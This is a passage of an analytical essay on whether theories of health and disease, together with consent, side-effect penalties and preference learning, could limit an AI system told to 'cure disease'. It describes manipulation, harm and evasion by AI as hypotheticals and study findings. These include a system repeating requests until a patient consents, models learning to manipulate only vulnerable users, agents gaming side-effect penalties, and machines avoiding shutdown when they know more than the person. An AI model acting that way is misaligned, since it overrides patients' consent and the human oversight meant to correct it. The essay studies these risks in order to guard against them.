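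Hofmann himself proposes accepting an enhancement only if its advocates specify what will become better and give adequate evidence that it will. He says they tend to confuse "better" with "more", as if a longer life or a higher IQ had to be an improvement. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who notes that people can say what makes a good coffee machine because it has a definite purpose, which a human being doesn't. Critics might call this requirement a bias towards the status quo, but Hofmann replies that anyone who claims to be improving something should be able to show it. Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, lends some support by arguing that the account of enhancement as whatever raises well-being needs a more differentiated understanding of well-being.

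For an AI system, this is a good rule against vague ambitions. It would stop a system from doubling everyone's memory because more memory sounded useful. It works less well against a redesign with a medical purpose. "This body will never have a disease" is a clear goal, and a capable system might produce excellent evidence that it could achieve it. The rule would help only if the system also had to show that the change would make life better for the particular person, and that person got to judge the evidence beforehand. Hofmann warns that enhancement may change people's values, so approval from people the system had already changed would be weak evidence.

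In a second paper, *Human Enhancement: Enhancing Health or Harnessing Happiness?* (2018), Hofmann concludes that the concept of health, like the concept of disease, sets no strong limits on enhancement, and that enhancement tends to expand what people mean by health. Health and enhancement both depend on vague values such as happiness and well-being. If he is right, a system that took its idea of health from current usage could raise its own target, much as new treatments lengthen the list of diseases under Cooper's theory.

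### Kowalik's claim that enhancement is self-harm

Michael Kowalik, an independent researcher, thinks the concept of health does rule out redesign, even when people want it. Kowalik (2021), in *Is Transhumanism a Health Problem?*, a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, is about transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. He argues in roughly four steps:

1. The only objective standard of human health is our species-typical anatomy and functioning.
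2. Transhumanists want to alter both.
3. It would be strange if altering an organism that is already healthy could make it healthier.
4. The standard isn't just one preference among others, because conscious agents exist only in relation to others of the same kind. Transhumanism is therefore self-harm.

Kowalik cites Boorse for the standard, but Boorse's version sets no upper limit and doesn't treat unusual anatomy as disease in itself, so it doesn't support Kowalik's conclusion. Kowalik's standard has both upper and lower limits, so it has the same problem with the athlete's heart. His third step may be right if health is the absence of disease, as Boorse holds, because a perfectly healthy person then can't become healthier. But a change could still leave that person's health undamaged.

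Kowalik accepts that his argument also counts against some ordinary medicine, since vaccines alter a healthy immune system and contraception suspends a normal function. Boorse has a good answer about vaccines. He imagines someone with a mutant immunity to the common cold, who would be healthy more often than other people because the immunity prevents disease. Neither the immunity nor the lack of it is a disease. A vaccine can likewise protect health without making the body abnormal in any way that matters. Kowalik has a stronger argument about contraception, which Boorse and Hundertmark also separate from health, though neither concludes that people who use it are harming themselves.

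The charge of self-harm depends on the fourth step, which is the weakest. If people need others of their own kind, someone who changed alone might lose something important, but if an AI system redesigned everyone together, they would all still have others of their kind. It is also unclear why stronger bones would stop someone from being the same kind of conscious agent as their neighbours.

A designer could still adopt Kowalik's standard because it is strict, whatever its philosophical faults. It would block the grey skin and the unbreakable bones, but it would also block vaccines and give the system a reason to make the deaf neighbour hear.

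### What each standard blocks and permits

The table assumes that the system's only goal is to remove whatever counts as disease or ill health under the standard. "Blocks" means that the change would count against that goal, though a system might still make the change if it prevented enough disease elsewhere.

| Theory or standard | Redesign it blocks | Redesign it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Boorse, with a changing population as the standard | Loss of a function that is still typical | Any upgrade, and inherited losses once they become typical |
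| Boorse, with present humans as the standard | Loss of any typical present-day function | Any upgrade, and changes to looks or build that leave function intact |
| Departure from normal in either direction | Changes that take a trait outside the present range | Making exceptional people average |
| Restoring an earlier state | Changes that go beyond the patient's earlier body | For conditions present from birth, whatever the designer's extra rule allows |
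| Hundertmark's Blueprint View | Loss of an ability the person would have in their design state | New abilities, and new organs that preserve the old abilities |
| Wakefield | Changes that cause a harmful dysfunction | Unwanted changes that leave every part working properly |
| Nordenfelt | Changes that stop people from reaching their vital goals | Bodies that people resent but can live with, and changes to the goals themselves |
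| Cooper | Changes that are bad for unlucky people and that medicine could treat | Unwanted changes that aren't bad for the person, or that nobody could easily have escaped |
| Complete well-being | Changes that leave anyone less than completely well | Changing people until they are content with their new bodies |
| Kowalik | Nearly all enhancement, including enhancement that people want | Making unusual bodies typical against their owners' wishes |

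## Limits that do not come from a definition of disease: consent, small changes and uncertainty about the goal

Kowalik's standard of health blocks nearly every redesign, but it also blocks vaccines. A designer could instead leave the definition of disease alone and limit what the AI system may do to people while curing them. Doctors already work under such limits. We don't need a theory of disease to see that a surgeon wrongs a woman by removing her tumour after she refused the operation, even though the operation cures a real disease.

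### A right to change one's body or leave it alone

The most familiar limit is informed consent. A patient gives it when she is able to make the decision, understands the treatment's effects and the alternatives, and agrees freely. Ranisch and Salloch date the rise of patient autonomy to the second half of the 20th century, so doctors practised without this principle for most of medicine's history.

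Consent usually lets a patient refuse what a doctor offers, but not demand any change she likes. In *Morphological Freedom*, Anders Sandberg (2013), who studies human enhancement, defends a wider right to change one's body as one wishes, or to refuse to change it. He calls this right morphological freedom and derives it from the rights to life and to seek happiness. People differ about what makes them happy, so they need freedom to pursue it in their own ways. That freedom is of little use to someone whose body other people control, so Sandberg argues that everyone also has a right to their own body.

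The right to refuse changes to oneself depends less on this argument than the right to make them. Someone who doubts that freedom includes a right to enhance oneself can still accept that nobody may change another person by force. A designer could therefore adopt the right to refuse without taking a side on enhancement.

Both halves are negative rights: they forbid interference but don't oblige anyone to help. If Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to provide it. The same right protects the woman with the bad knee from being given the grey skin she would have refused, even if her new body had no disease.

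Sandberg wants the right mainly because he fears compulsory medicine. He imagines a health official who notices that disabled people cost the state a lot of money and that new treatments could cure them. Many would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and identities around their bodies and would experience a forced cure as an attack. Sandberg thinks governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of medicine because their mistakes affect everyone, while an individual's mistakes mostly affect that individual. An AI system treating a whole population would be more centralised than any health ministry.

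Sandberg thinks banning force wouldn't be enough, because the official could still denounce people who refused a cure as irresponsible. An AI system could do something similar, for example by advising employers that unmodified workers were a bad risk. Sandberg therefore wants society to protect people with unusual bodies as well as their right to refuse treatment.

The right may also have limits of its own. Sandberg's *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* draws on the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who finds three possible foundations for a right to enhancement: human nature, people's interests and their autonomy. A right based on autonomy can't cover changes that destroy autonomy, and one based on interests excludes most requests to become permanently less intelligent. So a person who asked an AI system to make her content with whatever it decided might have no right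 to that change. Sandberg's earlier argument set aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a troublesome special case. That is understandable in a talk about tattoos and implants, but it leaves out the treatment that a system using Nordenfelt's theory might offer the climber.

### People who can't consent

Sandberg's argument covers only informed, consenting adults. A newborn with phenylketonuria cannot consent but needs a special diet within days to avoid brain damage, so parents and doctors judge what would be good for the child. With an unconscious adult, doctors usually rely on what the patient would probably want. Both decisions require some view of which bodily states are bad for people, and consent was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

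Germline changes, which pass to a person's descendants, are a harder case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their parents had signed a form that described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. The girls did not consent to the edits, and any descendants who inherit them will not have consented either. In *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, Sloat objects more generally that complete freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations.

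A ban on all heritable changes would be simple. Sandberg reads a UNESCO declaration as giving children a right to be born with an unmodified genome, but he finds that right hard to reconcile with the declaration's demand that children have the best possible health. He also points out that surgeons already operate on fetuses with certain defects, and he thinks this surgery changes the future person far more than current gene editing could.

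Consent doesn't settle whether to edit a child's genome before birth, because a child agrees neither to the edit nor to being born with a severe inherited illness. A designer might permit only edits that prevent serious disease. To apply that rule, the system would need a definition of disease, and the definition would have to be good because the people it changed could object only years later.

### Consent obtained by a persuasive system

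Some medical AI systems already deal with patients directly. Ranisch and Salloch mention systems that could ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent to tests and treatment. If a system needs a patient's agreement to finish its task, getting that agreement becomes part of the task.

The system might be able to get consent without lying. Suppose a woman who doesn't want a rebuilt body has a 1% chance of agreeing each time the system raises the subject, perhaps because she is tired or frightened that day. After 200 conversations, there is about an 87% chance that she has agreed at least once. If the system can act on her first yes, her earlier refusals hardly protect her.

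Language models can also change people's minds. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. The experiment doesn't show that a model could get someone to accept a new body, which is much harder than moving them a few points on a political question. But it is a reason not to judge a consent conversation by how often patients agree.

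Checking a sample of conversations may not reveal manipulation. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. If 2% of a hospital's patients were vulnerable in this way, staff who read 50 random transcripts would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none of them.

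The critic Dale Carrico argues, in work that Sandberg discusses, that real consent requires trustworthy information and enough security that nobody agrees out of desperation, as well as the absence of force. For Carrico, that security includes a guaranteed income and universal health care. Sandberg sees this largely as the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over what society should pay for. Sandberg may be right about the income, but the point about information applies whatever one's politics, because the AI system proposing to operate may be the patient's only source of facts about the operation.

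American transplant centres face a similar conflict of interest, and must give every living kidney donor an independent advocate who doesn't work for the patient waiting for the kidney. A designer could keep the system that proposes a treatment out of the consent conversation and require a waiting period before anything irreversible is done. The patient's advocate would still need a way to check the system's claims about risk, which would be difficult if no human doctor understood the treatment.

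### Putting a price on change

AI researchers have also tried to limit what a system does without asking anyone's permission, by penalising it for side effects. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed giving a system its ordinary goal together with a penalty for its overall effect on the world. For a medical system, the goal could be to make this total as small as possible:

total = D + w × d

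D is the amount of disease that remains, d is the distance between the changed body and the present one, and the weight w is the amount of disease that counts as much as one unit of change.

Suppose a woman has inherited very high cholesterol. The system could give her a daily drug, edit a gene in her liver cells, or replace her liver with a newly designed one. The numbers in this example are invented, and D covers the rest of her life.

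| Option | D | d | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 5 | Total at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| Drug | 8 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | **13** | 28 |
| Gene edit | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | **6** | 18 | 63 |
| Rebuilt liver | 1 | 7 | **1.7** | 8 | 36 | 141 |

The system chooses the option with the smallest total, which is the rebuilt liver at a weight of 0.1, the gene edit at 1, the drug at 5 and no treatment at 20. The choice changes at weights of 0.5, 2.5 and 12, even though her liver and cholesterol are the same in every column.

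Armstrong and Levinstein suggested starting with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system does something useful. That would work well for this woman, because she would get the drug once the weight fell below 12, and the designer could stop there. It would be harder across a population, because the weight at which one patient first got a useful drug might also be low enough for another to get a new liver.

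A large enough medical benefit can also outweigh any fixed penalty. At a weight of 1, the system would rebuild the whole body of the woman with the bad knee if that prevented her 40 future conditions and counted as a distance of less than 40. The designer could raise the weight to protect her, but above 2.5 the woman with high cholesterol would no longer get her gene edit. A fixed ceiling on distance would avoid this trade-off, but it might forbid a liver transplant for someone who would die without one.

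### Which changes count as large

The designer has to decide what to measure distance from. The obvious choice, the present body, causes a problem because bodies change by themselves. A system penalised for every departure from a child's present body could lower its penalty by stopping the child from growing.

It could instead compare the child with how the child would have developed without treatment. This creates a different problem, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2018 with a vase on a conveyor belt. A simulated agent earns a reward for rescuing the vase before it falls off and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a medical system that had saved a patient from a fatal illness could reduce its penalty by killing her, since she would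 have died without treatment. Krakovna's group proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the patient has recovered, doing nothing leaves her alive, so killing her would count as a change.

They measured side effects by the loss of states that the agent could otherwise have reached, which gives irreversible damage a large penalty. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalised actions that changed an agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Both groups tested their methods in small simulated worlds. Neither measure would do much to prevent grey skin. The first would not penalise it if the system could change the colour back, and the second would penalise it little because a patient's skin colour has little effect on what the system can achieve.

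Penalising irreversibility has another drawback. Sandberg observes that many people who modify their bodies value the change partly because it is permanent, so the penalty would be largest for some of the changes they most wanted.

Physical measures of distance do no better. A suntan alters many skin cells, while removing the climber's love of mountains might require changing relatively few brain cells. A single altered letter of DNA can cause sickle-cell disease, yet people are usually grateful for a donated liver even though its cells contain another person's DNA. A useful measure would have to give more weight to changes that matter more to people.

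Sandberg reports some evidence about which traits people consider closest to who they are. In a survey, 35% to 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and mathematical ability. Only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, which they considered more a part of themselves. A designer could use such answers to make a change in kindness count as a greater distance than a change in reflexes. But a system that relied on averages would misjudge individuals, and it could not learn from a survey of students how much mountains mean to the climber.

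In a 2021 review of this research, David Lindner and colleagues wrote that designers still had to choose the right baseline, measure of change and penalty size. In medicine, choosing the measure of change involves much of the disagreement about health. Someone who thinks losing a typical function is a large change, however the patient feels about it, will write a different measure from someone who thinks only the patient's wishes matter.

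### The charge of status quo bias

A penalty on distance treats stronger bones and weaker bones alike, which looks hard to defend. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of attitude. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some human trait owes an explanation of why its present level is about right. If they can't give one, they may simply prefer things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias.

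In their second test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical in the water is going to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and the therapy will now leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Most people would not want to undo the therapy just to get back to the original level, so it is hard to explain why they would have opposed the same increase without the chemical.

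The best reply is that a penalty on change can be justified without assuming that present bodies are ideal. Bostrom and Ord themselves accept that the risk and disruption of changing a trait can be good reasons to leave it alone. Both reasons are especially strong for a system whose measure of disease leaves out most of what people care about in their bodies, because a large change made to improve that measure could easily damage something it omits. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has also argued that a preference for existing valuable things need not be irrational. For example, someone may reasonably want to keep her own face without believing that it is the best face available.

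This reply supports caution about changes that a system chooses for people, but not refusing changes that people ask for. A designer could therefore set the penalty to zero for a patient's own well-informed request. The reply also doesn't help the woman with high cholesterol, who goes without a safe drug if the weight is above 12 so that her body can stay as it is.

### A goal the system has to learn

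Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue a fixed goal. It should begin without knowing what those preferences are and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. It would then treat an instruction to cure disease as evidence of what people want, and a patient's refusal as further evidence.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a simple case in which such a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. As a medical version, suppose a system is considering a redesign that would be worth 10 to a patient if she welcomed it and −20 if she didn't. It estimates the probability that she would welcome it as p. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 10p − 20(1 − p). If it asks, and she answers correctly, it goes ahead only when she welcomes the change, so the expected value is 10p. Asking is better by 20(1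 − p), which is never negative.

That advantage shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If the time and trouble of asking reduce the payoff by 1, the system should ask only when p is below 0.95. When p is 0.97, operating without asking would give better results on average. Across a million such patients, that policy would produce 30,000 unwanted redesigns. A rule requiring consent would prevent them whatever the system believed, which is a good reason to have the rule as well as uncertainty about the goal.

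The argument also assumes that the patient knows what is good for her. In 2024 Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues studied a version in which the machine has information that the person lacks. They found that even a machine with the same goal as a perfectly rational person would sometimes serve that goal best by avoiding being switched off. Medical systems would often have information that the patient lacks. The result resembles the old case for paternalism, that a doctor may override a patient because the doctor knows more.

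Learning preferences is difficult in practice too. Yu and colleagues describe methods that medical researchers have used for decades. In a "standard gamble", a patient chooses between living with an illness for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore normal health or kill her. The researcher varies the odds until she has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 90% chance of success, life with the illness scores 0.9 on a scale from death at 0 to normal health at 1. In a "time trade-off", she says how many years with the illness she would exchange for fewer years in good health.

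The answers can depend on how the researcher words the question. The scales usually put perfect health at the top, so they could measure how much a patient minds deafness but would fit badly with the view that deafness isn't a worse state at all. Surveys can produce an average score for a population, but Yu and colleagues warn that an individual's score may differ, so applying the average to that person raises a problem for autonomy.

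People may also not know what they prefer until after a change. Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who had a magnet implanted in a fingertip to sense magnetic fields. Huffman expected to notice static fields, but found he was more sensitive to motors and electric cables, and said the experience changed how he thought about objects. An AI system could not have learned how much he would value the implant by giving him a questionnaire beforehand.

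This problem is much worse when a system can change people's preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a system's goal when preferences can change, and reported in 2024 that each either allowed influence people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious. Uncertainty about the climber's wishes gives a system a reason to ask her about mountains, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the system should satisfy her current wishes or those she would have after treatment.

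### What "cure disease" might ask for

Anyone designing a system to learn what people want also has to decide which kind of wanting counts. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things that aligning an AI system with a person might mean, from following their instructions to doing what is morally right. If a smoker with emphysema tells a system to cure his lung disease, these meanings lead to quite different treatments.

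| What the system follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Remove whatever counts as lung disease, even by replacing lungs he wanted to keep |
| His intentions | Help him breathe more easily, because that is what he meant |
| The preferences his behaviour reveals | Leave his cigarettes alone, because he keeps buying them |
| The preferences he would have if informed and rational | Help him stop smoking, if that is what he would then want |
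| His interests | Take his cigarettes away if that would be best for him |
| Moral values | Respect his right to decide, and consider other people who need treatment |

The definition of disease matters most in the first row, where the system has little else to guide it. In the lower rows, the system needs a theory of rational choice, of well-being or of morality. Normativists would expect this, because they think questions about disease are already partly questions about values.

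Gabriel thought that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than for the one true moral theory. Such principles are hard to find when some people want to cure deafness and others want to preserve Deaf culture, but both groups might accept a rule that each adult decides for herself.

Whoever trains the system still has a lot of influence over the result. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that, instead of trying to satisfy preferences in general, AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate. Medicine is a promising place to try this because it already has such standards, including confidentiality and consent.

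### Developers' published rules

AI companies have begun to publish rules for how their models should handle broad instructions. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model working on its own should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. A written scope can set some of the limits that the penalty formulas were meant to set numerically. For example, a hospital could require separate approval for a gene edit without calculating how much the edit differs from a drug.

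Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the person's deeper aims, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term well-being. These considerations span several of Gabriel's categories, and the model has to balance them. The constitution also rules out influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, which bears directly on consent. If Claude can't find a way to do a task as specified, it should say so instead of getting around a safeguard.

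Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct gives more weight to control. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the company's models must stay within the bounds that operators request and may not expand their own goals. Any AI system they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. A medical system under this code couldn't decide by itself that curing diabetes also required changing everyone's appetite, or pass that job to another system.

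Under the draft, a model must also fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. If a system could eliminate an infection from a hospital only by deceiving a patient who had refused treatment, it would have to leave the infection there. The rules should take priority over an instruction as broad as "cure disease", which no system is likely to complete without breaking some rule.

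Autonomous work must also have an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it without new authorisation. An operator could easily write one for giving every patient on a ward a course of antibiotics, but would have trouble writing one for complete well-being.

The draft's order of authority is less reassuring for patients. According to Hennis, the code comes first, the operator's policies second and the user's preferences third. If a patient used a model deployed by a hospital, the hospital's policies would outrank her preferences. Hennis says this order doesn't change anyone's legal duties, so the law on consent would still protect her. But a patient in a country with weak laws would depend on the hospital's good intentions.

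These rules are also only a draft. The code applies to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to every model it hosts. When Hennis wrote in September 2026, the company wasn't yet using the code in training, but it plans to use a revised version from 2027. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, had already described the company's aim as building systems that focus on particular problems and fields, within limits. Specialisation would stop a medical system from reforming governments, but it would still allow the system to rebuild people's bodies, because that falls within its field.

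### What a concept of health would still do

A system that obeyed all these limits, asking adults before changing them, preferring small changes and remaining unsure what people wanted, would still have to decide what to offer. There are countless ways to alter a body, and a patient asked about thousands of them would soon stop reading the questions. The system could use a concept of disease to decide that it should mention a patient's tumour but not her eye colour.

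It could also supply the system's first guess about p, the probability that a patient would welcome a change. Most people want a tumour removed, and few want their skin turned grey. The system would then treat the fact that a condition is a disease as evidence about what a patient wants, and she could overrule that guess by stating her wishes.

Morphological freedom is a negative right, so it doesn't settle which changes other people must pay for. Sandberg suggests that a society might define a baseline of health to which everyone is entitled and leave further changes to be paid for privately. Setting that baseline would reopen the dispute over the two short boys, although a mistake would cost a family money rather than change a child against their wishes.

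Sandberg would go further and build the patient's wishes into the concept of health itself. He recommends a model by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, which defines disease as a failure of optimal functioning or of the functioning the patient desires. The patient's own genes set the standard of optimal function, so the system wouldn't have to compare her with a population. This handles the deaf neighbour's wishes better than Boorse's theory does, but it has trouble with the baby who has phenylketonuria, whose own genes contain the faulty instructions. A system designed to reduce disease would also have a reason to change what patients desire. Keeping consent as a separate rule avoids this, because the system gains nothing under that rule by making a patient easier to satisfy.

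For adults who can speak for themselves, a mistaken theory of disease would then usually lead a system to ask an unnecessary question or fail to offer help. The disagreement between the theories remains most serious for newborns and embryos. The deaf neighbour can tell a system that she isn't ill, but a deaf baby can't, so whoever decides for the baby will need some view about whether deafness is a harm.
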